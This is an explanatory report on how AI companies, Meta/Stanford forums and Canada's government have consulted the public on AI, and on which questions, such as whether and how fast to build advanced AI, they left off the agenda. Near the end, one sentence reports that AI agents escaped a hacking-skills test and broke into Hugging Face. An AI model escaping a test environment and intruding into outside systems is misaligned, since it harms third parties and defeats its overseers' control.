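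In a separate assembly in June 2023, OpenAI's partners gave the public some control over the agenda. A transcript published by PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, describes a survey of 1,000 Americans using a tool that ranks competing values, such as honesty against harmlessness. Their answers set the agenda for a later online forum. This is more control than most company exercises have offered, though the speaker's examples of values again concern how a model behaves.

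### What 80% agreement means

The new team's most substantial published exercise came two years later. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries said how the company's models should behave. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts that its researchers had selected, each with four possible answers. Three of the answers came from a model told to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four answers and explained their choices. They also rated a few ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

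*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the post that accompanied a dataset from the study, lists the twelve Model Spec principles behind the prompts. The team chose principles on which people might reasonably differ, including fairness, objectivity, empathy, erotica and gore, and the targeted manipulation of political views. One prompt was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants could say a lot about the tone and balance of the answer, but the task did not include the question of whether OpenAI should offer political information to hundreds of millions of people.

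On Polis, a participant who writes an unusual statement can find out whether others agree. Here, only the participant who wrote in a criterion saw or rated it. Hitzig and colleagues scored each criterion in the full dataset by multiplying its average rating, on a scale from −10 to 10, by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion that sixteen people rate at 5 on average scores 5 × 2 = 10, and so does a written-in criterion that its author rates at 10. The scoring therefore gives quite a lot of weight to a single person's criterion. An objection to the whole enterprise would more likely have been lost earlier, when the team used language models to remove criteria that were ambiguous, hard to apply or "largely irrelevant to the prompt".

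OpenAI compared the public's views with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same four answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

The figure is good evidence that people's preferences among answers largely match a model's interpretation of the Model Spec. It does not mean that 80% of people approve of the document, which the participants had not reviewed, or of OpenAI's right to write it. OpenAI notes that the ranking model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the text.

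The researchers then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly by hand and partly by using a model to search for wording the crowd would have preferred. OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed the proposals against its safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that participants could not have seen in a single prompt, such as mass political persuasion. They adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of the study.

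The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority. Users can override the defaults at the bottom, such as tone, but neither users nor developers can override the hard rules at the top. OpenAI said it would be less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranked rules, "especially at the platform-level". The public thus had the most influence over settings that users can often change themselves, and the least over rules that nobody outside the company can change. There is an obvious case for this, since few people would want a survey to loosen the rules on weapons, but it means that even on questions about behaviour, the public had less influence where the stakes were higher.

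### Forums that could have asked anything

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab have run Community Forums using Deliberative Polling, in which a representative sample answers a survey, reads briefing materials, discusses proposals in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents participants' feedback as a complement to advice from experts and other stakeholders.

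The first forum on generative AI took place in October 2023, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants considered 38 proposals on how chatbots should engage with users, grouped under twelve questions. These included whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a bot, what sources it should draw on, how human it should seem and whether people should be able to use one for romance. Two questions concerned personal data, but only whether a chatbot should use past conversations or online activity to tailor its replies.

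An independent advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and participants read arguments for and against each proposal. This is a much better basis for an opinion than a list of one-line statements. But the safeguards applied only to the proposals on the agenda. Stanford's software moved each group through these proposals, and the group's main chance to raise anything else came near the end of a discussion, when it wrote questions for the experts. A group could have asked why Meta was building chatbots at all, and an expert might have answered, but participants would not have voted on it.

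Anthropic could say that its training method couldn't use a proposal about release dates. That excuse doesn't apply to these forums, because a survey can include any proposal that someone can write in a sentence. Meta's published criteria say that a topic should be significant for society, involve hard trade-offs and reach beyond a single product. The pace at which companies release AI systems seems to meet all three.

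In November 2025 Meta held a forum on AI wearables, chiefly glasses that can record what the wearer sees. One of its guiding questions was who should decide the rules for this technology, which came closer to the issue of power than anything in the earlier exercises. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that, after discussion, 67.9% of the 319 American participants thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public. Governments deciding had 38.9% support. Companies deciding had 23.9% support, and nearly two-thirds opposed it. Participants could support more than one option.

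So a company did ask who should be in charge, and the public mostly answered that companies should not be. But the question was about how wearers use the glasses. None of the proposals in the report covers whether Meta should sell them or what it should have to prove first. For one set of proposals, participants imagined a world ten years in the future where people commonly wear AI glasses, and considered what rules they would want then. This is a fair way to get people thinking ahead, but it assumes that the product succeeds.

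Even after the discussion, fewer than 40% of the American participants expected AI glasses to help them do what they wanted or needed to do in daily life, and fewer than half thought that AI had a positive impact on their lives. Nothing on the agenda turned these survey answers into a recommendation. The Stanford report says in its conclusion that firsthand experience will help people grasp the possibilities of wearables. That may be right, but the same numbers could also mean that many participants did not much want the product.

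Before the event, 56.5% of the participants used a chatbot that Stanford had loaded with the briefing materials. The chatbot would not answer questions unrelated to those materials. This presumably kept it from making things up, but it also meant that anyone who wanted to look into an issue the materials left out had to go elsewhere.

Meta's summary, *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, accurately states that Americans consistently favoured "individual agency" in public and private settings. In a small omission, it does not mention how firmly they rejected rules made by companies, though it links to the full report, which has the figures.

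The same month, the Stanford lab ran a forum with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the forum asked 503 people in India and the United States how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. Participants liked agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but less so if the user had to give final approval.

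Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the forum as putting everyday people "at the center of decisions about AI agents". The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped convene it, was more guarded. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says that while people debate how much autonomy to grant agents, companies are already deploying them and "decisions are de facto being made". Alice Siu of the Stanford lab has said that the 2026 round will have more companies and a wider scope.

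### What reached the companies' own documents

Some of this input has had an effect. Meta says its forum on bullying in the metaverse played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", a tool that detects speech in virtual worlds. *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, the Stanford lab's account of the 2024 forum on generative AI, includes a promise by the partners that Meta would disclose more about how it uses the results. As of June 2026, Meta's disclosure for the wearables forum is that the product teams "receive briefings".

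OpenAI describes its procedure more specifically in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of changes, alongside problems found internally, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI says it has made many changes because of public feedback, which it gathers through forms, published criticism and exercises like the one in 2025. Outsiders have therefore influenced the document but have no part in approving it.

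The first of the Model Spec's three opening goals is to "iteratively deploy models that empower developers and users", so continued release is a premise of the text on which OpenAI consulted people. The document also contains promises about the company's own conduct, such as not optimising responses for revenue. OpenAI could therefore have asked people which commitments they wanted from the company, but the twelve principles behind the 2025 prompts did not include these promises.

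### Who asked, who answered, who decided

| Exercise | Remit | Answer options | Who decided what to do with the result | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Rules for a chatbot's behaviour | Agree, disagree or pass; add a statement after voting | Anthropic and CIP chose and reworded the principles | No; Anthropic trained a research model |
| Democratic Inputs grants, 2023–24 | Ways to decide rules for model behaviour | Varied by team; mostly votes on principles | OpenAI | No |
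| Meta forum on chatbots, October 2023 | Principles for how chatbots engage with users | Ratings of 38 set proposals | Meta | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec study, 2025 | Preferred answers to selected prompts | Rank four answers; rate or add criteria | OpenAI's internal reviewers | No |
| Meta forum on wearables, November 2025 | Privacy, and who should set rules for use | Ratings of set proposals | Meta | No; product teams get briefings |
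| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | How to use AI agents and where they add value | Survey before and after discussion | Each company | No |

None of these exercises asked how fast companies should release new systems, which makes that question a good case for the four-part test.

The first requirement is that affected people held the demand. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that 72% of Americans, and 78% of those who use AI most, would back a pause or slowdown in AI development to allow closer checks on each new model. The wording gives respondents an attractive reason to say yes, so the true figure may be lower, but it would have to be far lower for the demand to disappear. Timing is a bigger problem, because a poll from August 2026 is weak evidence of what Anthropic's participants wanted in 2023, though it is reasonable evidence of what people thought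 in autumn 2025.

In every case the remit excluded the question, and the seed statements, selected prompts and fixed proposals reinforced the exclusion. These limits applied to everyone, and the published records contain no sign that anybody aimed them at particular critics. In Debnam's terms, the evidence points to bias rather than covert control.

The developers also had a stake, because slower releases would cost them sales and might let a competitor get ahead. They could have taken up the question, since they set their own release dates.

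By this test, leaving the pace of release out of OpenAI's 2025 study and the November 2025 forums was probably a non-decision. This is only probable because the evidence that people wanted to raise the question comes from outside the exercises. For Collective Constitutional AI, it is unproven unless the submissions or other evidence from 2023 show that people wanted to raise it. A company might reply that governments should decide the pace of AI development. As with the library members who wanted longer Sunday opening, that is a good answer only if a public body then takes up the question.

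## What have governments asked, and what did their summaries leave out?

Governments decide whether to subsidise AI, whether public hospitals and schools use it, and what developers must prove before selling it. They could ask the public about any of these decisions. Canada's October 2025 consultation is the best case for checking whether they do, because its questions, raw answers and official summary are all available.

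The federal industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), gave the public 30 days to send input for a new national AI strategy. ISED's summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), published the following February, reports that over 11,300 participants gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six each. It was the largest consultation in the ministry's history. Meanwhile, a task force of 28 experts wrote 32 reports.

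### Twenty-six questions about how

The questions came under eight headings: research and talent, adoption, commercialisation, scaling up companies, safety and public trust, skills, infrastructure, and security. Only three questions were about safety and trust. The digital rights group OpenMedia complained in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the consultation asked "almost nothing" about harms and risks. That is a little unfair, since one security question was about emerging risks and one skills question mentioned AI's biases. But no question mentioned lost jobs, the energy that data centres use, or the rights of people whose work developers use to train AI. Britain had held a separate consultation on those rights.

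Several questions took adoption for granted. One began with "What are the key barriers to AI adoption" and continued with how government and industry could speed it up. Another was "How will we know if Canada is meaningfully engaging with and adopting AI?" A nurse who wants her hospital to wait for better evidence can answer the first question only by listing her own opinion as a barrier.

The format was more open than in most company exercises, because people answered in their own words and could reject the premise of a question. They could also write to the ministry without using the questionnaire, and it received nearly 300 papers and letters that way. So the questions discouraged basic objections, but people could still send them.

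The format may have put people off, however. In CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026), the pollster Alex Kohut said some people had probably given up because the questionnaire was long and had compulsory open-ended questions. He expected most replies to come from people who could fill it in during office hours. About 83% of participants said they were replying as individuals. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35% worked in information technology, but too few answered that question for the figure to represent all participants. In response to critics, the minister's office said the government had also held roundtables and talked to civil society groups, researchers and labour representatives.

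### How the ministry sorted the answers

ISED first used SimpleSurvey, a tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment in text. It then built its own system from four language models, made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned the answers, sorted them into themes and subthemes, and labelled them by question, heading and sentiment. Staff reviewed the results at several stages and put the success rate at 90% or more. ISED drafted the summary partly by paraphrasing or copying text the models had written.

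A 10% error rate would mean about 6,460 misfiled answers. If the errors were spread evenly, they would hardly affect the main themes. They would matter more if the models tended to misfile unusual answers, such as those that rejected the question. ISED knew that minority opinions might get lost, and outside researchers suggested a way to refine the search for them. But ISED did not publish its prompts or explain how it had measured success. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost also objected that participants could not opt out of having language models process their answers.

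Software can classify an answer correctly and still obscure the objection in it. Suppose someone answers the question about barriers with "We should not be rushing this into hospitals." A model could reasonably classify this as health care, low trust or opposition to adoption. Under either of the first two labels, the objection becomes a detail to deal with in a plan for adopting AI. This hypothetical case resembles the way Anthropic turned demands on companies into criteria for a chatbot's responses, but nobody outside the ministry can say how often such cases occurred.

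The only figures in the February summary describe the participants and the process. ISED wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, that concerns about premature deployment were "widespread" and that scepticism "runs deep", but it did not say how many people held any of these views. *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, published by the Canadian technology news outlet BetaKit when the summary appeared, noted this omission. It added that the main recommendations echoed what the minister and prime minister had been advocating before the consultation.

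### What the re-analyses found

*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, BetaKit's own count, reports that words related to AI's economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words related to its harms in 34.6%. Among narrower themes, economic growth came up in 35%, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. The official summary did not show that benefits and harms came up almost equally often.

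However, a keyword count cannot show what people thought of a theme. "Growth isn't worth the loss of privacy" would count towards both growth and harm, and "Stop fussing about ethics" would count as a mention of harm. The questions also supplied some of the vocabulary, including "talent", "industry" and "investment", which were among the ten most common word families. The environmental figure is more striking because no question was about environmental harm. But one question was about the "business enabling environment", so if BetaKit's list included the word "environment" on its own, part of the 27% may concern taxes and permits.

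BetaKit also took its four themes from the government's summary, so its count can correct the weight the summary gave each theme but cannot reveal themes the summary left out. The count had no category for people who did not want AI adopted, so it does not show how many of the 11,300 said this.

Polls are a better guide to what Canadians in general think. CityNews reported that in Kohut's online survey of 1,687 Canadians in November 2025, 60% wanted the government to be sceptical of AI and protect people from harm, while 40% wanted it to support AI for the sake of the economy.

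In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist examined how ISED had summarised its own experts' views. He gave all 32 task force reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and disagreements. The experts had argued that Canada was good at research but bad at turning it into products, and some partly blamed slow government. Some thought that grants sheltered companies from the market. Some wanted regulation soon, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt domestic firms. Geist found that ISED's summary had turned these arguments into a list of balanced priorities on which everybody seemed to agree.

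Geist also used language models, and asking them for disagreements makes them more likely to find some. But the reports are public, so readers can check the result. Much of the criticism that ISED toned down came from people who wanted Canada to move faster, which is evidence against the theory that the ministry was filtering out sceptics in particular. The summary seems to have played down disagreement on all sides.

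In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, law professor Teresa Scassa traced calls for regulation through the summary. She found them throughout the main text, including calls for "meaningful regulation" of the AI business and strict rules with penalties for generative AI. By her account, the conclusions mentioned only "regulatory clarity" and streamlined frameworks, along with a "general consensus" that trust depends on measures such as certification standards, audits and AI literacy. She argued that such measures amount to self-regulation without a law behind them, and called this "a rather convenient consensus". She slightly overstated the case, because the conclusions also mention strict liability laws, under security, but they do contain fewer and milder calls for new rules than the main text.

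The same thing happened to warnings about speed. In the main text, respondents worried about premature deployment and overhyped technology, and urged a cautious approach. The conclusions leave out the warning about premature deployment and say respondents wanted adoption to "move beyond pilots" under ethical standards and clear rules. The warning is also missing from ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, the web page that condenses the summary into a few bullet points per heading and that busy readers are most likely to see.

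ISED noted that its conclusions were not a "granular view" of the consultation. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, told BetaKit that such reports are only meant to give "a flavour" of the discussion. But the minister's foreword to the final strategy makes a stronger claim, describing its course as "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". Without counts, readers of the summary cannot check that claim.

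Readers can still consult the raw answers, which ISED (2026) published on the government's open data site on 2 February. Scassa credits the ministry for this and for disclosing how it used language models. Many governments do neither, which makes it impossible to compare the answers with the summary.

### A boycott and a second consultation

More than 160 organisations and individuals rejected the consultation while it was still open. In *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, an open letter published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, they asked ministers to extend the deadline to February 2026, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey. They objected to the survey's "leading language" and "predetermined framing". They conceded that AI might be useful in particular cases, but said the real question was whether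 its deployment justified the harm to people, the environment and democracy. The survey's 26 questions did not include this one.

The ministry kept its deadline. It did add a Black law student to the task force, but Scassa attributes that to a separate letter from Black academics. Courts in some countries can overturn a decision that follows an unfair consultation, but the signatories chose instead to stay away and organise their own consultation. One of them, OpenMedia, still sent the government a submission.

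People who boycotted the consultation do not appear in its data, so the official results may understate how many Canadians objected to the premise. Scassa noticed that the official summary does not mention the letter or the boycott. Someone who reads only the summary would not know that these people were missing.

The People's Consultation on AI opened on 21 January 2026. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), one of the groups behind it, used *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026) to invite people to have their say on "whether–and how" Canada should adopt and govern AI. The organisers supplied questions at different levels of difficulty, but people could write about whatever they thought important. They could also hold a discussion in their neighbourhood or workplace and send in the results. One supporter, Sophie Toupin of Université Laval, said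 democratic participation had to include "saying no".

The People's Consultation on AI had few participants. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that the organisers sent 65 submissions to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March. Some came from organisations or group discussions, so more than 65 people contributed, but the official "sprint" was still far larger. In a covering email, the organisers said these views were missing from the sprint because the groups lacked time and staff or were protesting.

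The submissions that Future of Good describes mostly asked for rules. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted human rights assessments of AI in the public sector, and another group suggested taxing companies that benefit from AI. Marita (2026), a participant who forwarded the covering email to a mailing list, browsed some of the other submissions and repeatedly found concerns about governance, regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright. But a parents' group in Vancouver questioned the premise, complaining that a sense of inevitability was driving the public debate. These are only samples, but they suggest that people who could say no to AI will often ask for conditions instead, so the question looks less risky to ask than an organiser might fear.

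### Did the agenda change?

The final strategy, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), appeared on 4 June. It rests on the assertion that "adoption will drive AI's benefits for Canadians" and aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. According to the Western Standard, Prime Minister Mark Carney said at the launch that the question was who would benefit from AI, not whether it would transform people's lives, because it would.

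The strategy's own figures might have prompted the government to ask whether to adopt AI, as well as how. It reports that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful, and half see it as a threat to humanity. ISED concluded from this and from surveys of AI training that low literacy and low trust are "the binding constraints" on adoption. In The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), Danica Pawlick-Potts of York University objected that the government was treating dissent as something to cure rather than understand. Cynthia Khoo, a lawyer who helped organise the People's Consultation, said the government had assumed that the only important question was "How?" before the country had considered "Should we?"

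Safety did become more prominent in the strategy, where protecting Canadians is the first of six pillars, than in the consultation, which had listed safety fifth of eight. The government has also introduced a privacy bill and a bill on social media and some chatbots. In July, the Government of Canada (2026) opened a second consultation, on transparency, which covered AI-generated content, the reporting of serious incidents and ways to track AI agents. The law firm Miller Thomson notes that it asked where existing law is sufficient and where there are gaps, and that legislation is one possible result. This gave people who want rules a better chance to argue for them than anything in October 2025, but it also did not ask whether to promote adoption.

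It is hard to say how much of this the critics achieved. Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says* observes that public debate had already moved towards safety by the time the strategy came out. One likely reason is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account, and when this emerged, the minister pressed the company for more safety measures. The previous government had also been working on privacy and online safety bills. Scassa said in National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy* that the government clearly had no intention of introducing a broad law on AI risks. The critics may have helped to widen the discussion of safeguards, but neither their consultation nor the strategy put the question of "whether" on the official agenda.

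### How typical is Canada?

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three other governments that asked for public comments on AI. Australia received 510, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, so Canada's turnout was exceptionally high. Still, only a tiny fraction of the population commented in any of the four countries.

Colombia released a draft roadmap for the "ethical and sustainable" adoption of AI two days before it opened the consultation, and gave people just over a week to reply. The final version came out six days after the deadline with the same structure and content. The ministry told researchers it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the document did not show where. The American notice contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Officials later said they had listened to concerns, but did not explain how these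 had affected their report.

Australia did more. It allowed two months, held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables, and published a response that linked public concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still concluded that none of the three governments had been responsive, meaning that none had really changed its policies because of the comments. That seems too harsh on Australia, since by their own account the government set up the expert group in response to what people had said.

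So Canada is fairly typical in how little of its policy can be traced to the comments. The paper offers less evidence about closed agendas, because Aaronson and Moreno studied what governments did with comments, not which questions governments failed to ask. Colombia's consultation, like Canada's, took adoption as its starting point. But the American one asked about making the weights of powerful models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) openly available, so a government can evidently consult on how developers release AI.

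### Excluded by the question or by the summary

A demand can go unreported because nobody asks about it or because officials leave it out when they summarize the answers. Both happened in Canada, and the four-part test gives different results for each.

The consultation did not ask whether the government should promote AI adoption at all. The survey questions were about how to adopt AI, so objectors had to raise the matter unprompted. Some affected people clearly wanted it considered, because they raised it in the open letter while the consultation was still running, which is better evidence of demand than exists for any of the company exercises. The government had a stake, since it had made AI central to its economic plans. ISED had its own conflict because it was trying to promote the technology and regulate it at once, as *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* argues about an earlier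 AI bill. The government could not have stopped AI worldwide, but it could have taken up the question, since it decides what it subsidises and what public services use.

On this evidence, leaving out the question of whether to adopt AI was a non-decision. Respondents could still raise it in the free-text boxes, but a question that only determined objectors raise does not get a public answer. Ministers also received an explicit request to rewrite the survey before the deadline, so the omission was unlikely to be an oversight. Nothing in the record shows that they meant to silence particular critics. They may have regarded adoption as settled by their election or by events abroad, whether or not that was a good reason to leave the question out.

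The summary is a weaker case of non-decision. The conclusions played down people's demands for binding regulation, and a minister who wanted "light" regulation stood to gain from this. But the survey had asked about regulation, the main text reported the answers, and the government then chose not to propose a broad law. This was therefore a defeat for supporters of binding regulation rather than a non-decision, although the conclusions may have made their side look smaller than it was.

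A stronger candidate for an omission is among the nearly 300 papers and letters that did not directly answer the questions. They came from individuals, academics, businesses, government bodies and non-governmental organisations, but ISED summarised only those from the last three groups. It therefore left out any letter from a private citizen who rejected the questionnaire and wrote in instead. The omitted papers and letters may not discuss whether to adopt AI, so somebody would have to read them to show that the summary excluded that question.

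## Have people been asked whether to build advanced AI, and how fast?

Critics of Canada's AI consultation wanted a say in whether their country should adopt AI. Two earlier decisions are whether companies should build more powerful systems at all and how fast they should do it. These two questions should be considered separately because many people who would eventually accept advanced AI still want it to arrive more slowly.

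### Who gets a say in a system's purpose

Public participation in AI usually starts after someone has decided what the system is for. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that had used participatory methods, in fields such as education, health care and content moderation. It coded each project by which decisions were open to participants and by how much power they had, from giving opinions to running the design process. All 80 projects took input on the user interface. Only 8 involved people with the goal of shaping the system's scope and purpose, and 8 let them influence the model itself, for example the threshold at which it flags a case. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (Gautam, 2024) cites the review but gives the figure for scope and purpose as ten, probably by mistaking 10% for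 a count.

None of the projects let participants rule out AI. But as Delgado and colleagues point out, they were "AI projects" by definition. A group that considered an algorithm and chose to hire another caseworker instead would probably not have been in the sample. Gautam mentions exceptional cases in which communities decide for themselves whether to use AI.

Better evidence comes from Delgado and colleagues' interviews with 12 of the papers' authors, who worked in universities, companies, the public sector and a non-profit. They said that time, money and management priorities limited them, and that often they could discuss only how an organisation would deploy AI, not whether it would. One had become "a little jaded" about companies' willingness to change course. Another admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought this was better than nothing.

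The review describes the situation in 2023, and many of the projects concerned specialised tools, such as systems for welfare agencies. Their participants could not have stopped a company from training a large general model. But if people seldom influence the purpose of a tool for their own school or clinic, they probably have no more influence over models that serve much of the world.

### Looking for the question in 2025 and 2026

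Five short searches, three of the web and one each of news and research papers, found no consultation, assembly or structured dialogue from these two years that was set the question of whether to build or pause advanced AI, or how fast to develop it. A search that small can easily miss a local exercise or one held in a language other than English. Several known exercises would still need checking individually, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels, both of which *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists as promising American examples. Another is the "Pro-Human Assembly", which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, names among its 2026 projects. The People's Consultation in Canada asked whether to adopt AI, rather than whether to build it.

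Even a keen advocate of public participation can treat the question of whether to build AI as closed. Rose, who used to work on public engagement at Meta, wants the public to set priorities for AI and experts to carry them out, but he also asks how to navigate the "inevitable rise" of a technology that people do not trust. Gautam calls this attitude AI Realism, the belief that AI is inevitable and part of the natural order, and recommends that designers explore alternatives without AI before deciding to use it.

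In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which works with Meta, held a Deliberative Poll on AI regulation. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI law. That law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI, so it does not cover how fast companies develop their largest models.

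The closest case is a Swiss citizens' assembly whose members chose their own issues. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were willing and able to attend, and a weighted lottery selected 40 of them. After hearing from experts, the members identified eight clusters of issues and cut them to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, ways to tell human creations from AI output, and responsible use.

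Any member could have asked whether more powerful AI should be built, but none of the assembly's 20 final proposals is about that or about a pause. Two call for more AI research and lasting public funding for it. In the preamble, members described AI as developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but they responded by urging politicians to act without delay. They also wanted to limit the decisions AI systems make autonomously and to keep the use of AI optional for everyone.

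This counts against the idea that an open agenda will automatically produce a demand to stop. But it is a single group of 40, and its proposals went to Swiss policymakers and Swiss society, who have little influence over the pace of development in California or Beijing. In addition, the organiser was an AI research centre, one of its professors gave the introductory talk, and one proposal suggests funding EPFL. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they did not feel steered, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI.

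*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the questions their sponsors give them.

### What polls show about the demand

Polls cannot replace consultations because respondents do not study the issue, discuss it or make recommendations. But polls can show whether a demand exists, which is the first part of the test.

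In October 2025 FLI published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. More than 800 people signed it, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They supported a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Republic World, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026) and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would give the public something like a veto, but the Statement does not explain how to measure that buy-in.

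FLI also published a poll from the weeks before the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 US adults were "not bought in" on superhuman AI and 16% were. The 64% includes two groups who would vote differently in a referendum. 30% of all adults surveyed thought nobody should ever develop such AI, and 34% would accept it once developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe.

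Just under two-thirds of the same sample supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must therefore have supported both, which was possible because respondents rated each approach separately.

Polls on pace show similar results. In a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). When Fox News offered registered voters a choice, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). In a March 2026 Ipsos poll listed by the consumer group Public Citizen, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, while 76% felt that people need to keep up with it.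 Those answers are compatible if people want development to slow down but expect to have to keep up with it anyway.

The wording of a poll question can make one answer much more likely. In the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements, and FLI reported that more than eight in ten rejected "fast-and-loose development", a description few people would defend.

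The best evidence on wording comes from a survey that varied the alternatives. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters. One question offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The next paired the same ban with mandatory safety standards, and a separate question asked about smarter-than-human AI without offering any alternative.

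| What the survey offered | Stricter option | Other option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control: agree or disagree | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

This survey can be truthfully cited to show either that most voters prefer a ban or that only a fifth do, depending on the options offered. The AI Policy Institute reasonably concludes that voters were mainly rejecting the unregulated option. A consultation that offered only a ban or no rules would probably also get a majority for the ban, and that majority would probably collapse if the organiser added standards as an option. Putting the question of whether to build advanced AI on the agenda therefore doesn't settle much until someone has also chosen the alternatives.

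People may also want slower development without wanting to be consulted about it. The British petition *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* (Parallel Parliament) called for a national assembly whose recommendations the government would have to enact. It closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures. Many petitions fail because hardly anyone hears of them, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that there is strong public demand for assemblies. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people most wanted international scientific organisations to decide on advanced AI, along with national regulators and independent scientists. Technology companies came fourth. There is good evidence that Americans don't want companies to settle these questions alone, but much less evidence that they want to settle them personally.

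### Pace becomes an open dispute

In the summer of 2026, AI companies themselves began to argue about how fast to develop AI. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic called in June for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might need to slow down voluntarily to give society time to catch up.

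More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, left the industry and accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives".

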